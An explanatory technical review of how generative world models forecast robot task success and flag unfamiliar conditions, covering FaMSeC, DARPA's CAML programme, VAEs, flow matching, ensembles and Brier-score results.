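# Competency assessment for autonomous agents with deep generative models

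## Competency, normal operation and generative models

Competency assessment means estimating how well an autonomous system, such as a robot, a drone or a game-playing program, will do a particular task under particular conditions. Engineers have long done something similar for other machines by calculating safety margins. This is harder for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody can tell by inspecting the finished system where it will stop working. One approach is to pair the system with a generative model, a separate machine-learning model that has learned what the system's normal operation looks like. Before a task starts, the model forecasts how likely the system is to succeed. During the task, it raises an alarm when events no longer match normal operation.

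Before sending a small delivery robot to an address two kilometres away, a dispatcher wants to know how likely it is to arrive within half an hour. If the chance is poor, the dispatcher might send a van instead. Suppose the estimate is 90% and the robot sets out, but halfway there the rain turns to ice and the wheels begin to slip. The estimate was based on ordinary pavement conditions, so the dispatcher should no longer rely on it and needs a warning before the robot slides into the road.

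The *agent* is the software that makes the robot's decisions. The wheels, the battery and the weather are part of its surroundings. At each moment the agent works from a *state*, a set of numbers describing the situation (position, speed, heading), and takes an *action*, such as braking or turning left. The rule that picks the action is the *policy*, usually a trained neural network. A *rollout* is one run of the task from start to end, real or simulated. It produces a *trajectory*, a record of alternating states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ...).

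A *generative model* learns the probability distribution of its training data and can draw new samples from it. Trained on photographs of faces, it produces new faces; trained on trajectories, it produces new trajectories. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from the present state and a chosen action. The two categories overlap. A world model that always returns a single best guess is not generative, and a generator of faces does not model a world. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, built one that is both, using a recurrent variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that carries a memory from step to step. It learns the distribution

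p(s₁, s₂, …, s_T | s₀; a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1}),

which is the probability of a whole sequence of future states given the starting state and the actions taken. Only s₀ comes from the real environment. The model generates every later state, and any policy can supply the actions. Because the model draws from a distribution, two simulated deliveries from the same depot can end differently. If 90 out of 100 arrive in time, the forecast is 90%.

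*Normal operation* means the conditions and behaviour represented in the monitor's training data. It can include undesirable behaviour. If the robot clipped every kerb while engineers were recording that data, clipping kerbs is normal. A situation unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar.

### What competency means

Acharya and colleagues define an agent's competency as "our belief in its performance and the expected outcomes under given starting conditions". Their example is an aircraft that reports 80% confidence in reaching its target within 10 minutes. Under this definition, a robot's competency is always relative to a particular task and starting point. The outcome can be success or failure, but also the time taken, the top speed reached or the completion of an intermediate step.

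Taken literally, the definition equates competency with our belief, so an agent becomes more competent whenever a forecaster makes an optimistic mistake. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by separating perceived from actual competency. It defines competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of an agent if it is to perform tasks up to some standard. Assessment then measures how far the agent can meet that standard. Someone has to state the standard, such as a deadline, a minimum rate of successful deliveries or a tolerable number of complaints from the public.

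Their definition is also wider, since it covers how the agent gets its results as well as what results it gets. The narrower definition is how well an agent can be expected to achieve a stated outcome from given starting conditions. It is easier to use in a monitor, which has to output a number, but the stated outcome then has to include any limits on how the agent acts. For example, a robot that always arrives on time by driving through flowerbeds would rate highly if punctuality were the only stated outcome, so the outcome would also have to include avoiding the flowerbeds.

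### The five factors of FaMSeC

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate their ideas with a doughnut truck that must cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang. Sensors along the roads give clues to the gang's position, and a human supervisor can approve or cancel each trip. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), splits the question of the truck's competency into five questions, some of which a generative model can help answer.

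| Factor | Question | What a generative model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | Will the results meet the standard? | Simulated rollouts, from which to estimate the odds |
| Model and data validity | Do the agent's models match what it observes? | A measure of how improbable the observed events are |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the shortcuts taken to compute it? | Simulated rollouts, though the reference policy for comparison must come from elsewhere |
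| Alignment with user intent | Does the agent's objective capture what the user wants? | Nothing directly |
| Past performance | What does earlier experience, including that of other agents, suggest? | Nothing directly; this needs records |

The outcome factor reduces many simulated rollouts to a single score. Let z be the result of a run and z\* the minimum acceptable result. U is the average amount by which runs exceed z\*, counting runs that fall short as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting runs that exceed z\* as zero. In its simplest form, the score is (U − L)/(U + L), which ranges from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run exceeds the standard). Suppose z\* is 0 and a run is equally likely to end at 25 or at −5. Then U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is about 0.67, even though the odds of meeting the standard are even, because the score depends on the size of the gain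 as well as its likelihood. Where only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues use the odds of success instead.

A low outcome score can mean that the task is too hard or that the solver has not found a good policy. In one set of 10,000 simulated trips, the truck followed the best possible policy, but the gang still caught it slightly more than half the time, so the score was negative. On an easier map with several escape routes, the score dropped to −1 because the solver had not finished computing the policy. A supervisor would want to respond differently to these two cases, which is a good reason to report solver quality alongside the outcome score.

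There is some evidence that such reports help people. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online decided whether to approve or cancel simulated doughnut runs. Those who saw both the outcome and the solver-quality reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and said they trusted the planner slightly more.

The paper works out a detailed computation only for these two factors. For model validity, statistical tests exist when the probabilities of moving from one state to another can be written down. When a deep neural network represents those probabilities instead, the paper describes designing such tests as an open challenge. This gap matters because model validity is the factor an alarm depends on.

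### Forecasting and detecting

Forecasting and raising an alarm are separate tasks, and a model can do one without the other. A forecast takes a starting state and a policy and returns a probability, which can be checked against the outcomes of many runs. An alarm takes observations during a run and returns a *novelty score*, which rises as the observations depart from the model's predictions.

Acharya and colleagues attempted only the forecast. In simulated tests, their model's probabilities were more accurate than those of two simpler models. They acknowledge, however, that it captures only *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or hidden variables and would remain even with more data of the same kind. It does not capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of data or poor fit, and they leave out-of-distribution situations to future work. If the delivery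 robot's world model were trained only on dry pavement and then used to forecast a trip over ice, it might well simulate a hundred dry-pavement trips and return 90%, with no indication that the estimate was unreliable.

FaMSeC offers one way to combine the two tasks. If the truck or the gang makes a move that was very unlikely under the agent's model, the agent can recompute its outcome forecast from the new position. This helps when the situation has changed but the model is still accurate, as when the gang turns up on an unexpected road. It helps much less when the rules have changed, because the new forecast comes from the same model, which is based on the old rules.

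A situation is unfamiliar when it differs from the agent's training data, but that doesn't mean the agent is incompetent at its task there. A robot can easily cross a street unlike any in its data, and it can fail on a street it has crossed a hundred times.

### The DARPA programme

Much of this vocabulary developed around a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (DARPA, 2019) announced the programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which aimed to build learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. The announcement singled out changes in weather and lighting as conditions that affect a machine's competence without anyone being told.

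Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. For each car, the rider has an estimate of performance and an indication of how much experience supports it.

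The call for proposals, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the work into four areas. Systems were to remember the conditions they had met and summarise their own behaviour as strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". From these they were to produce statements of competency that a person could understand. The fourth area was demonstration on military platforms. Four companies (SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems) won contracts totalling $20.9 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* described a plan for three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations. DARPA also funded the work of Acharya and colleagues, although they do not name the programme in their paper.

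The programme's results are hard to establish. The official programme page, DARPA's *CAML*, marks the programme as complete but lists no results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, restates the aims and also gives no results. BAE Systems, a contractor, announced that its first software release could detect when a system enters an environment it wasn't trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* (2020). Charles River Analytics, which also received CAML funding, described a project on robot navigation that included slippery conditions. Neither announcement reports how often the software was right.

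Israelsen and colleagues record a useful set of questions from CAML for judging a competency report: whether it covers everything that influences competency, whether it gets the effect of each influence right, whether the predicted levels of competency are accurate, and whether the agent then keeps to the level it reported.

### Why train on normal operation

A team could build an alarm by training a classifier on deliveries labelled as successes or failures. This has the advantage of learning about failure itself, and it should work where future failures resemble past ones. But a robot that fails on one delivery in 200 has to make about 20,000 deliveries to yield 100 failures, and some of those failures will wreck the robot or hurt somebody. Staging failures is quicker, but a team can stage only the ones it has thought of.

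The collection would never be complete anyway. Israelsen and colleagues point out that every agent rests on assumptions, not all of which its designers considered. The doughnut truck's designers may have modelled the gang's usual behaviour but not considered how strange weather affects the roadside sensors. A sophisticated agent makes an enormous number of assumptions, and checking them all during a task could take more computation than the task itself. Designers also cannot list in advance every way the assumptions might break. Even when an assumption breaks, the agent may not fail. For example, the gang's motorcycles may break down too.

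The argument is aimed at the practice of checking assumptions one by one, but it also applies to failure classifiers, because a list of known failures covers only the broken assumptions that someone has already encountered. The argument rests on engineering experience, without measurements of how much the missing assumptions matter in practice. If nine in ten of a robot's failures were of three familiar kinds, a classifier for those three might well be the better choice.

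Training data for a model of normal operation is easy to collect, because a working robot produces successful runs all day. The model learns what those runs look like and gives a high novelty score to anything improbable. Ideally, it can detect ice, a jammed wheel or a football rolling under the chassis without anyone having named these causes beforehand. However, the score measures difference rather than danger, and its usefulness depends on how broad the recorded runs were. A robot recorded only in summer may well raise the alarm at the first fallen leaves.

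The argument is also stronger for the alarm than for the forecast. A world model trained only on successful deliveries has no examples of failed ones, and is likely to simulate too many successes. Acharya and colleagues instead trained theirs on trajectories of random actions, to explore the environment thoroughly and avoid tying the model to any one task.

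## Collecting data and training the model

The people who record the training data decide what a failure monitor treats as normal. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to wipe up spills using demonstrations that contained only white and grey towels, so a green towel was unfamiliar to their monitor, FAIL-Detect. The robot did fail more often with the green towel, but the towel would have been just as unfamiliar if the robot had wiped perfectly.

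### Where the recordings come from

Acharya and colleagues trained the model on data from random actions, which produce a wide range of good and bad consequences. But an arm moving at random seldom pushes a ball to a chosen target and leaves it there, so the data probably contains few examples of the states that a skilled policy visits most. The method is also suited to simulators, because it would be unsafe to let a real delivery robot steer at random beside a road.

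Engineers often train monitors for real robots on successful human demonstrations, which they may already have recorded to train the policy. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, had one operator perform each simulated surgical task 250 times and each task on the physical robot 100 times, and trained both the policy and the monitor on these recordings. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, had 83 recordings of successful runs in which a technician more than 7,000 miles away steered a two-armed robot as it handled cables in a data centre.

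Such recordings leave out failures and the habits of other operators. Huang and colleagues list their use of a single operator as a limitation. Some acceptable behaviour is also rare in the recordings. The cable robot sometimes reached for a cable and gave up. This is not a failure, but the training data contained few such attempts, and the model's uncertainty usually rose when one occurred.

Huang and colleagues also compared novelty scores for successful policy rollouts and expert demonstrations, to check whether even the policy's successes score as unusual because it moves differently from the human it imitates. The successes scored as slightly more normal than the demonstrations. Their median score was 2.2% to 8.4% lower.

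Training on the policy's own successful rollouts avoids the question. Ward and colleagues trained their monitor on 1,028 such rollouts from a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. This approach requires a policy that already works, and the recordings may go out of date when someone retrains it. They also omit anything the policy never does. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used a broader dataset, recorded in simulation while two robots were learning to walk. It ranges from random movement to competent walking, with about 6 million steps for each robot.

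A collection of successes also doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, which is the gap that matters most for forecasting. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in publicly released world models for robot arms. After extra training on the official data for a set of simulated tasks, one model rated 80% of 484 failing action sequences above the midpoint of its scale of predicted success. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to data that contains only one action for each situation, which a model can fit without learning how the outcome depends on the action.

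Their remedy, CureWM, starts from a successful demonstration, keeps the first actions, and alters the later ones by varying amounts, for example by opening the gripper too early. The team then runs the altered sequence to see whether it fails, and adds the result to the training data either way. This cut the 80% to between 30% and 43% across four trained models. But in the model with the lowest figure, the share of successful runs wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

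The kind of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues found that, for the same number of failures, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values predicted for success and failure, while training on fresh failures by the policy produced a gap of only 0.014. An altered demonstration comes with a successful run from the same starting point, so the model can learn which change in the actions made the difference. A policy's failure usually has no matching successful run.

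Adding failures to the training data can be a mistake when the model is used as an alarm. If the failures are unlabelled, the model learns to treat dropping a cable, for example, as normal operation. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) keep failures in the data but label them. A classifier then recognises the known kinds of failure, and a separate measure of uncertainty covers situations outside the data. This approach seems better if a team can collect some failures.

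### State vectors, camera images and hidden variables

Acharya and colleagues describe each moment with a short list of numbers, four for a pole balanced on a cart and twelve for an arm that pushes a ball. A short list permits a small model and makes outcomes easy to check, since it includes the ball's position. But someone has to choose the items and have a sensor for each, and anything left off that affects the motion becomes a hidden variable.

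In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) deliberately left payload mass out of a simulated drone's state, although it varied between flights. The state had 17 numbers, including the wind, the temperature and the battery level. A heavily loaded drone and a light one can therefore start from the same recorded state, take the same actions and end up in different places. This variation looks random in the data, so it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more flights wouldn't remove it, but measuring the payload's mass and adding it to the state would.

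A model with memory can narrow down the possible payloads during a flight, because a sluggish climb suggests a heavy load. Before take-off, it has no climb data, so the best available forecast is a set of simulated flights spread over the range of payloads in the training data.

Cameras capture much that nobody thought to list, but also a lot of irrelevant detail. A single frame from the cable robot has 1280 × 720 pixels in three colours, or about 2.8 million numbers. Predicting them all takes a lot of computation, and the predicted picture must also be interpreted. Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VFMF* that a system that predicts a picture of a crash must still work out what the picture shows before it can avoid the crash.

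The usual approach is to compress the images with a frozen vision encoder, a network that others have already trained on a very large collection of images and whose weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues pass each 224 × 224 colour image through an encoder called DINOv2. They then compress the output with a small autoencoder of their own, because raw encoder features have too many dimensions for a generative model to handle reliably. The resulting latent has 16 × 16 × 8, or 2,048, numbers, compared with about 150,000 in the image. The world model works entirely in these latents and does not need to generate images. Boduljak and colleagues found that a learned autoencoder kept more of the useful information than principal component analysis, the standard linear method.

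Compression makes the part that needs training much smaller. The world model of Ward and colleagues has 569,700 trainable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the learned methods they tested it against. That figure excludes the frozen encoder, NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, which still has to run on every image. They acknowledge that their monitor inherits whatever biases the encoder has, which are not yet known. If an encoder gives wet tarmac and black ice nearly the same latent, further training of the world model will not separate them.

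A monitor may also make poor use of the images it has. Xu and colleagues noticed that FAIL-Detect's scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera views.

### The recurrent conditional variational autoencoder

Suppose a ball hits a post and goes left half the time and right half the time. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the two paths, which goes straight through the post. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) avoids this by adding a latent variable z, a few random numbers that represent whatever the recorded state doesn't determine. The model can then predict left for some values of z and right for others.

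The recurrent model of Acharya and colleagues is also *conditional*, because it predicts the next state given the earlier states and actions. The probability of a whole trajectory becomes a product of one-step probabilities, and during training the model does the following at each step t:

1. The encoder takes the state sₜ, the action aₜ and its memory of earlier steps. It returns a distribution over zₜ, as a mean and a spread for each number.
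2. The program draws a value of zₜ from that distribution.
3. The decoder takes sₜ, aₜ, zₜ and a separate memory of its own, and returns a distribution over the next state, sₜ₊₁.

In the standard form of the model, the encoder also receives the next state during training, so that zₜ can record which way the ball went. The equations in the 2022 paper give the encoder only the past, which means it can't tell the decoder anything that isn't already in the decoder's own memory. Anyone rebuilding the model from the paper should therefore check the encoder's inputs.

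Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded trajectories directly. That would mean adding up the contributions of every possible z, an integral that *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook-style review, describes as intractable. Training instead works with a lower bound on the log-probability, which leads to a loss to minimise:

L = Σₜ { −E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ, zₜ)] + β · KL[q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)] }

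Here q is the encoder's distribution, and E is an average over values of zₜ drawn from it. The *prior*, p(zₜ), is a distribution fixed in advance, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder assigned a high probability to the state that actually came next. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* multiplied by a weight β. The divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and it is zero when the two are identical. For a single latent number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the usual prior, the divergence is ½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²), or about 0.82.

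Without the KL term, the encoder could place "ball goes left" at z = 50 and "ball goes right" at z = −50. Reconstruction would be excellent, but forecasting requires drawing z from the prior, which almost always gives values between −4 and 4. The decoder would then receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Too much weight on the KL term causes the opposite problem. Early in training, the decoder makes no real use of z, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to make the encoder's distribution match the prior for every input. Then z is pure noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and the model loses the variety that z was supposed to provide. Acharya and colleagues therefore start β at 0, so that the encoder can store information, and gradually raise it to a final value above 1, since earlier work had found that a heavier KL term helps keep different features of the data apart in the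 latent space. No single value is best for every model. Huang and colleagues use 0.01 in their image autoencoder, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the size of the reconstruction loss differs between models.

After training, a forecast uses the decoder but not the encoder, because the encoder extracts z from recorded data and the future has not been recorded. The program draws z from the prior, the decoder turns it into a next state, and the policy picks an action for that state. These steps repeat until the task ends.

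Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so small errors grow. Ward and colleagues, whose model is also a kind of VAE, address this by training first on one-step predictions and doubling the prediction length every 16 passes through the data, up to 32 steps.

### Conditional flow matching

Several newer monitors use *flow matching*, which also turns random noise into a plausible sample, but by moving the noise gradually. A network learns a velocity for every position and time, much as a weather map gives the wind at every point. The noise moves at these velocities, and its final position is the sample.

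To make a training example, take a real data point x₁ and a random noise value x₀. Join them with a straight line and pick a random time τ between 0 and 1. The point on the line at that time, and the velocity along it, are

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁  and  u = x₁ − x₀.

Suppose the noise is −0.4, the data value is 1.6 and the time is 0.25. The point is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.1, and the target velocity is 1.6 − (−0.4) = 2.0. Given the point, the time and the context, the network should return 2.0. If it returns 1.7, the squared error is 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A real latent has thousands of numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

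The context makes the method conditional. In the surgical monitor of Huang and colleagues, the context consists of the last four latents from a camera and the next four commanded actions. The data point x₁ is the latent four steps ahead, about 0.4 seconds later on the physical robot.

Many lines cross at the same point. Noise of 0.6 and a data value of −1.4 also give 0.1 at time 0.25, but with a velocity of −2.0. If the two pairs were equally common, the network would do best to predict a velocity of 0 there. Unlike the averaging that sent the ball through the post, this averages only the direction of travel at that moment. By time 0.5 one line has reached 0.6 and the other −0.4, so the network can give each its own velocity. The learned paths therefore curve, even though every training line was straight, and they end at separate outcomes.

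To draw a sample, the program starts from fresh noise at time 0 and solves the differential equation

dx/dτ = F(x, τ, c)

up to time 1, where F is the trained network and c is the context. In practice it takes small steps. From 0.1 with a velocity of 2.0, a step of 0.25 leads to 0.1 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.6. The program then asks the network for a new velocity, and so on. Each step costs at least one pass through the network.

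The equation can also be solved backwards, from an observation to the noise that would have produced it, and alarms use this direction. Xu and colleagues train the FAIL-Detect network in this direction from the start and take a single large step. The network receives recent observations but no actions, so it is a generative model that can be used for an alarm, but not a world model that can simulate a delivery.

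### Training several models

Both kinds of model can describe randomness in their training data, but neither reliably indicates on its own when it is predicting outside that data. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard that is missing from the training data, and the world model's next picture shows the car somewhere safe. Each picture looks normal, so inspecting the predictions alone would not reveal the error.

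A common remedy is to train an *ensemble* of several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data is plentiful, but elsewhere their answers depend partly on their starting weights. The spread of their answers is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks predict a delivery robot's stopping distance. On dry pavement they predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, a variance of about 0.007. On ice, which is missing from their training data, they predict 0.6, 1.2 and 3.0 metres, a variance of 1.04.

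The networks' predictions may not differ on ice, because networks with the same design, trained on the same data, can make the same mistake.

Disagreement between networks must also be distinguished from ordinary randomness. If three networks all predict that a ball is equally likely to go left or right, their random samples will differ even though the networks agree completely. Seo and colleagues therefore subtract the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of the pooled prediction. The result is zero when every network gives the same distribution, even a wide one.

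A single VAE trained on scarce data tends to model its own errors as randomness in the world. To reduce this, Acharya and colleagues (2023) first trained an ensemble of recurrent networks. For each training trajectory, they picked one network at random, subtracted its forecast from what actually happened, and trained a VAE on the remainder. When they cut the data for the ball-pushing arm tenfold, the match between forecast and real trajectories held up better than with a single VAE. The method doesn't fully separate model error from randomness, because an error shared by every network in the ensemble stays in the remainder, where the VAE models it as chance.

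The obvious drawback of ensembles is the extra computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used ten networks to predict how car bumpers deform, which required ten complete training runs. With flow matching, every prediction also takes more computation, since each member has its own differential equation to solve. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), which tested an ensemble of three, calls this prohibitive for real-time use. The FAIL-Detect team left ensembles out of their comparison partly for the same reason.

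Some versions use less compute by sharing most of the network. Seo and colleagues train one world model and add several small predictors to it. Zymla and colleagues use one recurrent network with five output heads, and in an early phase train each head on its own random resample of the data. They compared this with dropout, which runs a single network ten times with different units switched off at random. They preferred the heads because dropout's usefulness depended heavily on how many units they switched off. A likely downside of sharing a network is that all the heads miss whatever it fails to represent.

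Zymla and colleagues also use the disagreement during training, stopping a simulated rollout once the heads' predictions diverge so that the model doesn't learn from its own unreliable predictions. On a four-legged robot, this took 72% fewer simulated steps than always running 32-step rollouts. Training on fixed 8-step rollouts gave a slightly lower error over 32 steps (0.274 against 0.288) but a higher one over 160 steps (0.458 against 0.389). The 160-step error matters more when a forecast has to reach the end of a long task.

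### What the different models cost

| Model | Training | Drawing a sample | Probability of a given input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Encoder and decoder trained together | One pass | Lower bound only |
| Normalising flow | Invertible layers, with a costly determinant at each step | Usually fast | Exact |
| Flow matching | Regression on velocities | Several passes | Obtainable, but costly |
| Diffusion model | Learns to remove noise from data | Often many passes | No closed form |
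| Adversarial network | Two networks in competition, often unstable | One pass | None |

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator to fool a second network, which tries to distinguish the generator's output from real data. GANs once produced the most realistic images, but they can suffer from *mode collapse*. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that a generator with this problem produces only a limited variety of samples. This is a serious defect in a forecaster because a GAN trained on deliveries might generate a thousand convincing smooth trips and no skids, which the dispatcher would read as a 100% chance of success.

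A *normalising flow* transforms noise into data through a chain of reversible steps, so the exact probability of any input can be computed. This requires a determinant that tracks how much each step stretches or squeezes space. *Efficient Regression-Based Training of Normalizing Flows for Boltzmann Generators* (2025) reports that these models have generally done worse than diffusion and flow matching, partly because the determinant is computationally demanding to calculate during training. In 2022, Acharya and colleagues chose a VAE over GANs, which were prone to mode collapse, and flows, which were slow and restricted the design of the network.

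Flow matching has largely removed the objection to flows. Continuous versions of normalising flows already existed, but training them meant solving a differential equation at every update. As *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes, flow matching needs only velocity targets during training, and the equation is solved only when generating samples. *Diffusion models* are closely related and learn to reverse a gradual addition of noise. They produce excellent samples but generally need many steps to do so. The FAIL-Detect team tested a diffusion policy and a flow-matching policy on the same simulated tasks. Under normal conditions, they ran the diffusion policy only 125 times per task, compared with 1,000 for the flow-matching policy, because it took much longer to generate actions.

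*Flow maps* are reducing the computation needed for sampling by learning to jump along the path from noise to data in one or a few steps. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) notes that computing probabilities with them still takes a lot of computation, so they help forecasts, which need only samples, much more than alarms that rely on probabilities.

Recent monitors often combine the methods. Huang and colleagues use a frozen encoder for the images, a VAE to compress its output and flow matching to predict what comes next. A small VAE-style model remains a sensible choice when data is limited or the monitor must run fast. Ward and colleagues' model was among the slowest methods they timed, but on an H100, a data-centre processor, it still produced more than nine scores a second, which was fast enough for their robot. *Foresight* (2026) instead uses a large pretrained world model, and lists the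 computation required and the delay as obstacles to running it on the robot itself, especially for tasks that demand quick reactions.

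## Forecasting success before the task starts

In their 2022 paper, Acharya and colleagues make a forecast as follows:

1. Read the starting state s₀ from the real environment.
2. Have the policy choose an action.
3. Draw the next state from the world model, then go back to step 2 until the task's time runs out.
4. Start again from s₀, for N simulated runs in all.
5. Count how many runs reached the outcome of interest.

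This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, a probability estimated by running many random trials and counting the results. The tests used a planner instead of a trained policy. At every step, the planner tried a batch of action sequences in a separate, deterministic network, scored each by its expected reward, and carried out the first action of the best one. Because the planner used a different network from the world model, it could make mistakes in the simulation, much as it could in reality.

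One of their test environments was Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes a ball to a target. From 100 simulated runs with one starting arrangement, they derived the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". They also give a 4% chance that the ball will exceed 0.8 metres per second, and distributions for when the arm first touches the ball and how long a joint spends stuck. A user who changes the deadline from 15 seconds to 10 can recount the same runs instead of simulating new ones. Israelsen and colleagues point out that repeating the forecast for a range of standards gives a "confidence profile". A dispatcher could use one to see whether a delivery that is unlikely to arrive within 30 minutes is likely to arrive within 40.

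The standard error of a proportion p from N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.83 and N = 100, this is about 0.04, so the model's true figure could easily be anywhere from 76% to 90%. Four times as many runs would halve that range but would not correct errors in the world model, because every run comes from the same model.

### Generalized Outcome Assessment

A simple success rate treats a delivery that is one minute late the same as one that never arrives. Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) extends FaMSeC's outcome score to ranked categories, so that the size of a miss counts. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe how it works. The designer numbers the possible outcomes from worst to best and picks the lowest acceptable one, z\*. If P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in outcome z, the score starts from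 the ratio

R = Σ_{z ≥ z\*} (z − z\* + 1) P(z) / Σ_{z < z\*} (z\* − z) P(z).

The numerator weights each acceptable outcome by how far it exceeds the standard, with 1 added so that a run that only just meets the standard still counts. The denominator does the same for the shortfalls. Conlon and colleagues then convert R to a scale from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

GOA = 1/(1 + e^(−R)).

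As printed, this formula can't be right. R is a ratio of two sums that are never negative, so it is never negative either, and the sigmoid of such a number is at least 0.5. The paper gives R a range from minus to plus infinity, which is true of log R but not of R. It also labels scores below 0.25 "very bad confidence" and scores from 0.25 to 0.4 "bad confidence", and the printed formula could never produce either. Israelsen and colleagues, whose outcome score GOA extends, apply the same kind of S-shaped function to the logarithm of the ratio. The printed formula is almost certainly missing a logarithm. With it restored,

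GOA = 1/(1 + e^(−log R)) = R/(1 + R),

which is 0 when every run falls short, 0.5 when the two sums balance and 1 when every run meets the standard.

The error can change the score a lot. Suppose a delivery robot can never arrive (0), arrive very late (1), slightly late (2), on time (3) or early (4), and these outcomes occur in 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20% of simulated runs, respectively. The standard is 3. The numerator is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, the denominator is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.7, and R is about 1.14. The corrected score is 0.53, which Conlon and colleagues would label "fair confidence", while the printed formula gives 0.76, or "very good confidence". For a robot that nearly always fails, with R = 0.1, the corrected score is 0.09 and the printed formula gives 0.52.

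Even the corrected score is not a probability. In the example, 60% of runs meet the standard, but the score is 0.53. The score also depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Splitting "slightly late" into two categories would push the worse outcomes further from the standard and lower the score. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their version, a moderately good score can come from likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from likely small losses with a small chance of a very large gain. A user who would care about the difference should see the whole distribution. Acharya and colleagues use the plain odds of success, which lets anyone check the forecasts against what happens.

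A GOA score can still help an agent choose between tasks. In Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, a simulated vehicle had to deliver cargo to one of three places across ground with craters and dust. Over 100 attempts with fixed obstacles, it made significantly more deliveries when it headed for the place with the highest score than when it chose at random. The world model was a copy of the simulator with every obstacle marked, so the experiment tested how useful a forecast is when the model is accurate. The forecast becomes out of date if the obstacles move after it is made.

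### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their forecasts, Acharya and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)².

A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

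"Competency assessment for autonomous agents with deep generative models" reports 1,000 forecasts in each of two simulated environments. In CartPole, success meant keeping the pole upright for the whole episode. In Pusher, the ball had to reach the target and be moving slowly. The paper compares the recurrent variational autoencoder with a probabilistic network without memory, which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and a deterministic network with memory, which always returns a single prediction.

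| Environment | Recurrent autoencoder | Probabilistic network | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| **CartPole, average** | **0.145** | **0.218** | **0.312** |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |
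| **Pusher, average** | **0.088** | **0.199** | **0.162** |

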